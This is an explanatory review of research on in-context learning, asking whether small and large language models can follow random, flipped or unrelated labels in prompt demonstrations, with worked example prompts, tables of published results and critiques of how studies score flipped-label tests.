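# Do only large language models learn arbitrary label mappings from examples in the prompt?

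## What a model can learn from labelled examples in a prompt

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Until about 2020, people usually adapted a model to a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad, by training it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changed its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested a method that left the weights unchanged. They put some examples, typically 10 to 100, into the prompt (the text the model receives as input), added a new case without its answer, and let the model continue the text. This method is called in-context learning, and each example, an input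 together with its label, is called a demonstration.

The name leaves something open, as Brown and colleagues noted in a footnote. The model might learn the task from the demonstrations, or it might only recognise a task that it had already met in training. A model that has processed a great many reviews already tends to put "positive" after praise. That tendency, the label a model favours for an input before it sees any demonstration, is its prior. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities names. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a known task and then answers from its prior. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. The difference has an exact form. Under pure task recognition, the probability of an answer depends on which inputs and which labels appear in the prompt,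 but not on which label stands beside which input:

$$p(y \mid x_{test}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{test}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

An experimenter could shuffle the labels among the demonstrations without changing the answers. Most experiments on the question vary this idea by keeping the inputs, changing the labels, and seeing what happens to the answers.

### One prompt with four sets of labels

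Take four short film reviews as demonstrations and a fifth as the test. With natural labels, the label words fit the task and each one is correct:

```
Review: A warm, funny film.            Label: positive
Review: Dull from start to finish.     Label: negative
Review: I would watch it again.        Label: positive
Review: The plot makes no sense.       Label: negative
Review: A delight to the last scene.   Label:
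```

When the labels in the prompt match a model's prior, the model can answer "positive" either by relying on that prior or by learning the mapping from the examples. Ordinary tests of in-context learning use such labels, so a good score on them doesn't show which the model did.

With random labels, the words are the same but chance assigns them, as if someone had tossed a coin for each review:

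```
Review: A warm, funny film.            Label: negative
Review: Dull from start to finish.     Label: negative
Review: I would watch it again.        Label: positive
Review: The plot makes no sense.       Label: positive
Review: A delight to the last scene.   Label:
```

The prior still gives "positive". A model that relied only on the demonstrations would see one good review labelled positive and one labelled negative, and the same for the bad reviews, so it could only guess and would be right about half the time.

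With flipped labels, the natural words change places systematically:

```
Review: A warm, funny film.            Label: negative
Review: Dull from start to finish.     Label: positive
Review: I would watch it again.        Label: negative
Review: The plot makes no sense.       Label: positive
Review: A delight to the last scene.   Label:
```

Now the prior gives "positive" and the demonstrated mapping gives "negative", so a single answer shows which of them won.

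With unrelated labels, the words mean nothing for the task, but the assignment is consistent:

```
Review: A warm, funny film.            Label: bar
Review: Dull from start to finish.     Label: foo
Review: I would watch it again.        Label: bar
Review: The plot makes no sense.       Label: foo
Review: A delight to the last scene.   Label:
```

A model that has learned the mapping answers "bar". A model that relies only on its prior must guess, because the prior favours neither word.

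Flipped and unrelated labels are a little more complicated in real experiments. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels. On a two-class task, flipping half the labels amounts to random labelling. With more than two classes, it is unclear what flipping should mean. Wei, Wei and colleagues left their six-class task out of the flipped-label test, whereas Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, rotated the labels of three-class tasks, replacing each label with the next. Unrelated labels are not always neutral, either. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" is biased towards the negative class, so they paired symbols with classes at random for each prompt.

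### The random-label result of 2022

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-label test on six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations. They read each model's answers in two ways, so the paper counts 12 models. The direct method takes the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method takes the label that makes the input most probable. The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and hate-speech detection, and ten multiple-choice tasks. The two largest models, GPT-3 and the 13-billion-parameter model, were tested on only six of the datasets because of the cost.

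Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification (on macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight) and 1.7 points of accuracy in multiple choice. With either kind of label, scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then scored nearly 10 points lower in classification, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

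Other parts of the prompt mattered more. Replacing the task's inputs with sentences from a news corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. When the prompt held only inputs or only labels, instead of pairs, the models did about as well as they did with no demonstrations, or worse.

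Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels. Models do learn if the term also covers adapting to the kind of text, the set of label words and the format. Under the stricter definition, demonstrations mostly help a model use an ability it already has, and in-context learning may fail on any task whose mapping the model did not absorb in training.

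This was the view of 2022, and it met objections within the year. Min and colleagues had themselves reported a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that on one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. All-wrong labels are a harsher test than random ones, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 0 to 5 points. The same paper allows a better comparison, because it fits lines to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels on 17 datasets. In one set-up the average slope was about 0.31, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. Random labels on a two-class task are wrong about half the time, so this slope would imply a loss of around 15 points. Slopes for single datasets ran from slightly below zero to 0.815,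 and the flat ones belonged mostly to tasks that the models could barely do. A model that is already guessing loses no accuracy when the labels are random, so these tasks pull the average loss down.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reran the test on newer open models. They looked at the probability a model gives to the right label as well as at whether that label comes first. Wherever a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made it significantly worse, and their most capable model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse on all nine tasks. They offered four reasons why the 2022 experiment saw so little:

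- it did not measure probabilities, which react sooner than accuracy does;
- it stopped at 16 demonstrations, and the damage from random labels grows with their number;
- only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more;
- some of its scores may have been close to guessing level.

The third reason has support from Pan and colleagues, who found that random-label accuracy stays roughly flat as models grow while correct-label accuracy rises.

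Random labels hurt accuracy, sometimes badly, but they leave models well above chance, and that part of the 2022 finding has held up. On a four-way animal-naming task in *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters reached 78–92% with correct, balanced labels and 45–73% with random ones, where guessing would give 25%. The paper still starts from the older premise that random labels barely hurt.

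A test with random labels cannot show whether a model is able to follow a mapping, because random labels contain no mapping. Falling back on the prior is a sensible response to noise, even for a model that could learn a mapping. Flipped and unrelated labels do contain one, so they can be used to test this ability.

### Two ways to score a flipped-label test

Scores on these tests are easy to misread. Papers agree on scoring random-label tests against the true labels, but they score flipped-label tests in two ways. Wei, Wei and colleagues kept the true labels as the standard, so a two-class score below 50% means that the model is following the demonstrations. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, flipped the labels of the test items as well, so a score above 50% means that the model is following the demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues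 also scored against the flipped labels, as did *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025). A two-class score of 30% can therefore mean that the model mostly followed the flipped labels in one paper and mostly resisted them in another.

The follow rate is the share of test inputs that a model answers according to the demonstrated mapping. On a two-class flipped-label test, it equals 100% minus accuracy on the true labels if every answer is one of the two labels. Wei, Wei and colleagues report that the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with natural labels to 22.5% with fully flipped ones, so its follow rate was 77.5%. (In a 2023 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and Zhou call the model code-davinci-002, which looks like a slip.) Perfect flipping would have given text-davinci-002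 a follow rate of about 90%, because it would still have misjudged about one review in ten after swapping the labels.

The other reference point is chance, which is 50% with two classes. A follow rate above chance on flipped labels counts as overriding the model's prior. At chance, the demonstrations have stopped the model from following its prior, but it has not adopted the new mapping.

Krishna Kumar tested LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, with eight flipped demonstrations on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. The model gave the true label 47.4% of the time and the flipped label 52.6% of the time. These sum to 100 because the paper excludes invalid answers. On MNLI, a three-class task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 58.9% and 27.0%, and the remainder went to the third label, so one score can be found by subtracting the other from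 100 only when there are two classes. The paper's headline measure, the "semantic override rate", counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. Flipping changes every label, so no answer can match both, and the rate is zero for any model of any size. It is therefore no evidence that small models cannot flip. The 52.6% score on SST-2 is better evidence, and it is very close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

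### The claim about size

Model size here means parameter count, which ranges in this literature from a few hundred million to 540 billion. OpenAI never published the counts for some of its models, so researchers have had to assume their order by size. A base model is trained only on text prediction. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow diverse instructions, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as a very general task. This extra training changes a model's behaviour but not its size, so a comparison across sizes can mislead if it mixes the two kinds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for example, human raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, built on the GPT-3 architecture, to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*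 (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from small models, and that performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then climbs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes abruptness in its account of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also defines emergence as sudden, but notes that researchers dispute the suddenness.

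Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the ability to learn arbitrary labels from a prompt emerges only in large models. They reported that small models depend on the meaning of the label words and lose much of their accuracy when unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar" replace them, while large models lose little. They also reported that when the labels in the examples are flipped, small models keep answering from what they learned in training, while large models override it.

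The two parts of the claim require different abilities. To use "foo" and "bar" as labels, a model has to learn which word goes with which kind of review, and its training has given it no conflicting association. To follow flipped labels, it also has to give the mapping in the prompt more weight than an association that training has reinforced many times. A model could do the first and fail at the second, so a small model that scores well above chance on unrelated labels would count against the first part of the claim but not the second. Evidence against the second part would have to come from a small model with a follow rate above chance on flipped labels.

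## Flipped labels: the evidence that only large models follow them

The claim that small models keep following their priors rests mainly on one experiment. Wei, Wei and colleagues gave 18 models from five families prompts with flipped labels and measured how much the answers changed.

| Family | Kind of model | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI base models | ada, babbage, curie, davinci | about 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 175 billion |
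| InstructGPT | OpenAI models trained further to follow instructions | text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 | unpublished |
| Codex | OpenAI models for writing code | code-cushman-001, code-davinci-001, code-davinci-002 | unpublished |
| PaLM | Google base models | three sizes | 8, 62 and 540 billion |
| Flan-PaLM | instruction-tuned PaLM | three sizes | 8, 62 and 540 billion |

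The GPT-3 sizes are third-party estimates, and the InstructGPT and Codex models are ordered by assumed size. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three models share training data and procedure and differ only in size.

### How the test worked

The test used six two-class datasets: SST-2 (film reviews, positive or negative), SUBJ (sentences, subjective or objective), QQP (pairs of questions, duplicates or not), RTE (pairs of sentences, where the second follows from the first or doesn't), FP (sentiment in financial news) and ETHOS (hate speech or not). PaLM skipped RTE, because 32 demonstrations from that dataset overran the longest prompt the model could take. For each dataset the procedure was the same:

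1. For every test input, the researchers drew 16 demonstrations per class at random from the training data, so each prompt held 32. Each test input got its own set.
2. They wrote the demonstrations in a plain "Input: … Output: …" format. Nothing in the prompt named or described the task, so the label words were the only hint about what it was.
3. They swapped the labels on a random share of the demonstrations and raised that share from none to all.
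4. They asked the model to label the test input and compared the answer with the true label. Each dataset supplied 100 test inputs.

Suppose a model labels a share $a$ of the test inputs correctly when the demonstrations carry natural labels. If every label in the prompt is flipped and the model follows the new mapping perfectly, it swaps all its answers, and it is then right exactly where it used to be wrong:

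$$\text{accuracy on the true labels} = 1 - a$$

A model that starts at 100% accuracy would end at 0%, and one that starts at 80% would end at 20%. A model that ignored the labels would stay at $a$.

Results with only some labels flipped are harder to interpret. With a quarter of the labels flipped, 24 of the 32 demonstrations still show the natural mapping. A model that followed the majority of the demonstrations would keep scoring $a$ until about half the labels were flipped and then drop suddenly, while a model that copied the mixture in the prompt would decline in a straight line. Both would finish at $1-a$. The final point, where all 32 demonstrations agree with each other and contradict the prior, is the best test of whether a model overrides its prior.

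With only 100 test inputs per dataset, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 5 points on one dataset and about 2 points for an average over six. That is precise enough to support the main results, which are gaps of tens of points, but a difference of a few points on one dataset could easily be due to chance.

### What the models did

With no labels flipped, larger models scored higher than smaller ones. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' scores hardly changed, and they often stayed above chance even when every label was flipped. The large models' scores fell well below chance. The average score of text-davinci-002 over the datasets fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the way to the 9.7% it would have scored by following the flipped labels perfectly. The lowest score for a PaLM model was 31%, which means it followed the flipped labels at most 69% of the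 time. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models never fell below chance at any size.

The small models' flat scores could mean that they failed to notice the mapping, or that they noticed it and gave it too little weight. Wei, Wei and colleagues also rescored the flipped-label answers, counting those that followed the demonstrated mapping as correct, and compared the results with the same models' scores when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The models almost always did worse with flipped labels, and the gap was widest for models of middling size. For text-curie-001 on SST-2, the gap was 74 points. That model scored 94% on SST-2 with unrelated labels in a separate table of the paper, so it probably followed the flipped labels around 20% of the time. It could clearly learn which reviews went with which word, but when the words were "positive" and "negative", it mostly answered from its prior.

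According to a footnote, the smallest models sometimes gave an answer that was not one of the two labels. For example, they tried to answer a question from QQP instead of saying whether it was a duplicate. Such answers lower accuracy on the true labels but don't match the flipped labels either. For these models, 100% minus accuracy therefore overstates the follow rate, and a slight fall in accuracy is not evidence that they were starting to follow the flipped labels.

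### GPT-3 and SUBJ

The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, does not fit a simple rule about size. It has about 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM model, but when every label was flipped, its accuracy fell only to chance, so it did not reliably follow the flipped labels.

Part of the reason may be that davinci was bad at some of the tasks. On QQP and RTE it scored at chance, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. If $a$ is 50%, then $1-a$ is 50% too, and the test gives the same result for a model that flips and one that doesn't. But this can't be the whole explanation. If $a$ had been 80% on the other four datasets and davinci had flipped perfectly on all of them, its average would have been (4 × 20 + 2 × 50) / 6, or 30%, which is far below chance. It must have fallen well short of flipping perfectly on the tasks it could do.

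Wei, Wei and colleagues dealt with this by counting every GPT-3 model as "small" because they all behaved like small models. This makes the headline claim partly circular, since GPT-3 can't be a counterexample to "only large models flip" if its 175-billion-parameter model counts as small because it doesn't flip. A more careful reading is that great size was not enough, and that something else about the models that flipped also mattered. We also can't attribute the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 to size, because OpenAI has not published the size of the second model. Wei, Wei and colleagues also chose not to use the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families to measure the effect of instruction tuning, because they did not know whether the two were built on the same base models.

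Later accounts also fail to convey the GPT-3 result. Krishna Kumar, for instance, summarises the 2023 experiment as showing that GPT-3 can eventually flip labels and smaller models cannot.

The other awkward result comes from SUBJ, where accuracy fell as labels were flipped for every model in every family, including the smallest. Wei, Wei and colleagues took this to mean that flipping is easier on SUBJ even for small models, but wrote that they did not know why. One possible reason is that the prior is weak. Text on the internet often puts "positive" or "negative" near opinions about films, but few writers label their sentences "subjective" or "objective", so a model may have little to override. Each model's score with no demonstrations would help test this. Small models also beat chance on SUBJ with unrelated labels, so its mapping seems easy to pick up from a prompt.

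The results on SUBJ show that the average over datasets hides variation between tasks. The contrast between large models, which followed flipped labels, and small ones, which did not, was clearest on FP, RTE and ETHOS. Whether a model follows flipped labels depends on the task as well as the model, so any size threshold for doing so would differ between datasets.

### Why the result was surprising

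Larger models have usually learned more from their training text, which is why they do better with natural labels, and Wei, Wei and colleagues presumed that they also have stronger priors. A stronger prior should be harder to override, so if the labels in the prompt counted equally for every model, the largest models would be the least likely to follow flipped labels. For large models to follow them, the weight they give to the demonstrations has to grow with size faster than the strength of the prior does.

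*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured both quantities in four base models of the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained twelve demonstrations of a two-way distinction: animals or food, English or Spanish, question or statement, good or bad. Every prompt appeared once with natural labels and once with the same two labels swapped.

Instead of counting right answers, they used log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable one answer is than the other. Here a positive number means that the model favours the label the demonstrations point to, and zero means that it finds the two labels equally likely. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words push the same way. With flipped labels, they push in opposite directions. Writing $R$ for the part that follows the demonstrations and $P$ for the part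 that follows the words' meaning:

$$\text{natural} = R + P, \qquad \text{flipped} = R - P$$

Half the sum of the two measurements gives $R$, and half the difference gives $P$.

| Parameters | Log-odds, natural labels | Log-odds, flipped labels | Demonstrations ($R$) | Word meaning ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
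| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The influence of word meaning grows with model size, as Wei, Wei and colleagues had presumed. From the smallest model to the largest, it grew about 2.6 times, while the influence of the demonstrations grew about 3.6 times. In the smallest model, the two almost exactly cancel. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the log-odds are 1.05 in favor of the flipped label, which makes it nearly three times as probable as the natural one.

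Gao and Gao describe this as the 2023 curve reproduced inside one family. The direction is the same, but their models are much smaller. The largest is the size of the smallest PaLM, so the shift towards the demonstrations was already under way among models that the 2023 paper would have called small. The scores are also not directly comparable, because an average of log-odds doesn't measure how often a model follows the flipped labels. A few prompts with very high values can raise the average even if the model does not follow the flipped labels on many others. At 1.7 billion parameters, the flipped-label figure is indistinguishable from zero.

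### The same pattern in Llama models

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the closest repetition of the 2023 experiment. Shi and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models, whose weights and sizes are public, at 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used both the base versions and the chat versions, which were trained further for conversation.

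Shi and colleagues used five two-class tasks, including SUBJ, and the same method of flipping a growing share of the labels while scoring against the true ones. Their prompts held 16 demonstrations in total, half as many as in the 2023 paper by Wei, Wei and colleagues, which used 16 per class. They cite that paper for the number, but the sample prompt in the Llama paper shows that they counted the total. They repeated every run with five random seeds and used 1,000 test prompts per dataset, compared with 100 in the 2023 paper. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error for one dataset in one run is under 2 points.

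The results agreed with the earlier ones. With natural labels, the larger Llama models were more accurate. As the share of flipped labels grew, the small models' accuracy stayed flat and rarely dropped below chance, while the large models' accuracy fell much further. The effect was at least as strong in the base models as in the chat models. Shi and colleagues plotted these results but did not state scores in the text, so their paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for exactly how often the models follow flipped labels.

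This result extends the 2023 evidence to a model family from another developer. It also shows that 70 billion parameters can be enough for a model to override its prior, even with only 16 demonstrations, whereas GPT-3 did not do so with 175 billion parameters and 32 demonstrations. The Llama models were three years newer, and the comparison is another sign that parameter count is a proxy for something broader, such as how much text a model has processed or how well its developers trained it.

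Wei, Wei and colleagues called following flipped labels an ability and a form of symbolic reasoning. Shi and colleagues see it as a weakness because it shows larger models being more easily distracted by noise in the prompt, an idea they also develop in a mathematical theory. "Noise" describes half-flipped labels, which are random, better than fully flipped ones, which are perfectly regular. A model that follows fully flipped labels has learned a consistent rule that contradicts what the words mean. Whether that counts as a strength depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt intended the rule.

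### Large models after 2023

The models in these two experiments were released between 2020 (GPT-3) and 2023 (Llama 2). Later flipped-label tests have mostly used small models. Krishna Kumar tested models of up to 12 billion parameters, and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* covers models as small as 1.2 billion, which learned flipped labels on some tasks. Tests of newer large models are rare, and the most similar ones differ from the 2023 design in important ways.

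In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested flipped labels on models that take images as well as text. The demonstrations were yes/no questions with the wrong answer, such as "Yes" to whether there are two cats in a picture that does not show two cats. The base models had 4 to 80 billion parameters, and most of the study used prompts with only four or eight demonstrations. The small models failed to follow the flipped answers when the demonstrations were picked at random, but followed them when the demonstrations' text resembled the test question. Xu and colleagues presented choosing similar demonstrations as a way to get smaller models to show a behaviour that earlier work had linked to model size.

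Following flipped labels is probably harder here than in the 2023 test. The model gets only four or eight demonstrations instead of 32, and when the question is about what a picture shows, the flipped answer contradicts the image as well as the model's training.

The most recent evidence on the largest models comes from a slightly different test. For *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,500 prompts around false rules in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, statistics, history and computer science. Each prompt states a pseudoscientific claim, gives several worked examples that apply it consistently, and then asks a question to which the false rule and the true one give different answers. The prompts never mark the rule as false, but they contain hints that it does not apply, for example that it is somebody's personal theory. The researchers therefore counted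 the true answer as correct and following the examples as an error.

| Model | Followed the false rule | Gave the true answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.9% | 12.9% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.5% | 33.4% | 10.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.5% | 37.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 53.2% | 39.2% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.7% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.4% | 49.6% | 10.0% |

All six models set aside textbook knowledge in a large share of their answers, so recent models can be led away from what they learned in training. These figures are not equivalent to follow rates on the flipped-label test, because a model that gave the true answer may have been unable to follow the examples, or it may have understood them and taken the hint that they did not apply. GPT-5.6 Sol's 40% could reflect better judgement. The prompts also state the rule in words, so a model doesn't need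 to work it out from the examples.

Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 base models of different sizes, and their results differ from the 2023 curve. Among answers that matched either the true rule or the false one, the 0.6-billion-parameter model followed the false rule 72% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 76%. Over the same range of sizes, accuracy on a general test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain why the small models followed the false rule so often. Removing both the stated claim and the examples raised the share of true answers by about 44 points on average across the Qwen3 models. Removing only the examples raised it by 30 points and removing only the claim by 8, so the examples misled the models more than the claim did. On this kind of task, even very small models follow examples that contradict what they know, and larger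 models do so only slightly more often.

The 2023 paper appears to be the latest evidence on how models above 70 billion parameters handle flipped labels in text classification. PaLM, at 540 billion, seems to be the largest model of published size tested this way, and no one has published a repeat of the test on a newer base model of that class. Repeating it would require access to a base model, because instruction tuning changes how readily a model follows flipped labels, and the companies that train the largest models often offer the public only the tuned versions.

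## What small models do when labels contradict them

Wei, Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of small models hardly changed when the labels in the prompt were swapped, and Kossen and colleagues quote them as saying that small models "do not change their predictions when seeing flipped labels". Flat accuracy is weak evidence for that claim, because accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks first. A model can react strongly to the demonstrations and still give the same answers. It can also follow the demonstrations on some inputs and not on others. Most of the later, more detailed experiments on small models found that the labels do change what the models do, though often not enough to reverse their answers.

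### Random labels and the probability of the right answer

Kossen and colleagues tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks. They filled the prompt with as many demonstrations as it could hold, gave them either correct or random labels, and averaged the results over 500 sets of demonstrations. Besides accuracy, they recorded the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right label. It is 0 when the model is certain of the right label and −0.69 when the model splits its probability evenly between two labels. On a two-class task, random labels can therefore lower it by at most 0.69 unless they push the model towards the wrong answer.

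The table shows how much worse each model did with random labels than with correct ones on film reviews (SST-2) and on MQP, a task of judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing.

| Model | SST-2, log likelihood lost | SST-2, accuracy lost (points) | MQP, log likelihood lost | MQP, accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 | 28.4 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.41 | 19.8 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
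| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.51 | 34.8 | 0.29 | 19.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.20 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.13 | 3.6 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.34 | 20.2 | 0.06 | 11.2 |

On film reviews, the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters reacted to the labels nearly as strongly as the one with 70 billion. On MQP, only the largest model lost much accuracy when the labels were random. The small models struggled to beat guessing on MQP even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose, and their small losses don't show that they resisted bad labels.

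The Falcon rows show that a model can react to random labels while its accuracy barely changes. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 95% for a good review when the labels are correct and 62% when they are random. Its log likelihood drops by 0.43, but it still answers "positive", so its accuracy is the same. Falcon 7B lost less than 7 points of accuracy on SST-2, and its instruction-tuned version lost less than 4. An experiment with 100 test inputs per dataset, like the one by Wei, Wei and colleagues, could easily miss a change of that size.

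This explanation doesn't cover every model, because LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell 28 points, a drop that is obvious without looking at probabilities. LLaMA-2 had room for more demonstrations (140 on SST-2, against 67 for Falcon), but that doesn't explain the difference, since the original LLaMA 7B had room for only 66 and still lost 24.6 points. How much of the effect shows up in accuracy seems to depend on the model family.

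For the small Falcon models, a few randomly labelled demonstrations sometimes gave a better log likelihood than no demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues attributed this to task recognition. Correct labels still did much better.

### A task that no model had seen

A model that reacts to random labels is using the labels, but this doesn't show that it can learn a mapping from them. To test that, Kossen and colleagues needed a task that could not have been in any training data. They took the last 151 messages that two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace chat service, and removed 42 low-quality ones, such as bare links and missed-call notices. This left 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other. They cut each message to at most 200 characters and asked the models to say who had written it. Half the messages were 68 characters or shorter, and a typical one was a line about when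 to meet.

No model could have a prior about how these two people write. Always naming the more frequent author would be right about 53% of the time. Every model except Falcon 7B Instruct did significantly better than guessing, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence that a base model of 7 billion parameters can learn a new mapping from a prompt. The evidence is narrow, since all 500 runs drew on the same 109 messages by the same two people, and general knowledge of writing styles may have helped the models. Because the models had no prior here, the task also doesn't test whether they can override one.

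### Eight flipped demonstrations

Krishna Kumar tested that directly in eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using eight classification tasks, prompts with one, two, four or eight demonstrations, and five random draws of demonstrations for each set-up. The paper concludes that models of this size cannot override what label words mean, because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition. But as noted earlier, the way the paper computes this rate makes it zero even for a model that flips perfectly. The paper's text describes the rate as correctness under the flipped mapping, which would be the follow rate, and that was well above zero.

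Another of the paper's arguments has a similar flaw. On a two-class task, even a model that follows the flipped labels perfectly must give up accuracy to do so. Krishna Kumar writes that models follow the prompt more only by giving up accuracy, and treats this as a sign of failure.

The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix are more useful. These are the results on SST-2 with eight demonstrations, where the last column is 100% minus the column before it:

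| Model | No demonstrations | Natural labels | Flipped labels | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 63.8% | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.2% | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B (tuned) | 89.6% | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
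| Gemma-3-1B (tuned) | 48.9% | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B (tuned) | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

None of these models ignored the labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 45 points of accuracy, and eight demonstrations cancelled its prior without reversing it. The base version's follow rate of 62.6% is above chance, so it partly overrode its prior. Its accuracy fell about 65% of the way from 91.9% to the 8.1% that perfect flipping would have produced. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the base model had a follow rate of 58.9%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 93.4% with no demonstrations, had one of 63.0%. Krishna Kumar doesn't report how much these scores varied across the five draws, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that no model in this range can flip.

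Across the five two-class tasks and eight models, accuracy on the true labels fell below 50% in 13 of 40 cases when the demonstrations had flipped labels. In some of these cases, the demonstrations did not override the model's prior. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.8% with flipped labels but only 42.9% with natural ones. With a single demonstration, it scored about 33.5% whichever label the demonstration had, so it was probably giving one answer most of the time regardless of the prompt. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, the Llama base model scored 34.6% with flipped labels but only 40.5% with no demonstrations. Its guesses already matched the flipped labels 59.5% of the time, so the demonstrations had little left to overturn. The film reviews are the best evidence of overriding because the models' priors there were strong and correct.

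With no demonstrations, Gemma-3-1B scored 48.9% on SST-2, about chance. With eight demonstrations whose labels were all flipped, it scored 66.9% on the true labels. This looks like task recognition, in which the demonstrations show the model what kind of answer to give and the model takes the answer itself from its prior.

Krishna Kumar's design made the flipped labels harder to follow than the test by Wei, Wei and colleagues did. Krishna Kumar's prompts had 8 demonstrations, compared with 32 in the earlier test. Every prompt in Krishna Kumar's sentiment tests also began by telling the model that it was a sentiment classifier and should label the review as POS or NEG, whereas Wei, Wei and colleagues did not name the task. Following that instruction means giving the true sentiment, while following the demonstrations means giving its opposite. A model that gave the true sentiment may have been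 obeying the instruction, and the results can't distinguish that from an inability to flip the labels.

### Confused or following?

A model can score near 50% on a two-class task by following the flipped labels on half the inputs, or, if the test is balanced, by giving the same answer to every input. Models sometimes do the latter. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, with diffusion models, which refine a whole stretch of text in repeated passes. When "circle" and "square" replaced "positive" and "negative" as labels, all five architectures gave an answer that did not depend on the test input, even though the demonstrations were balanced between the classes.

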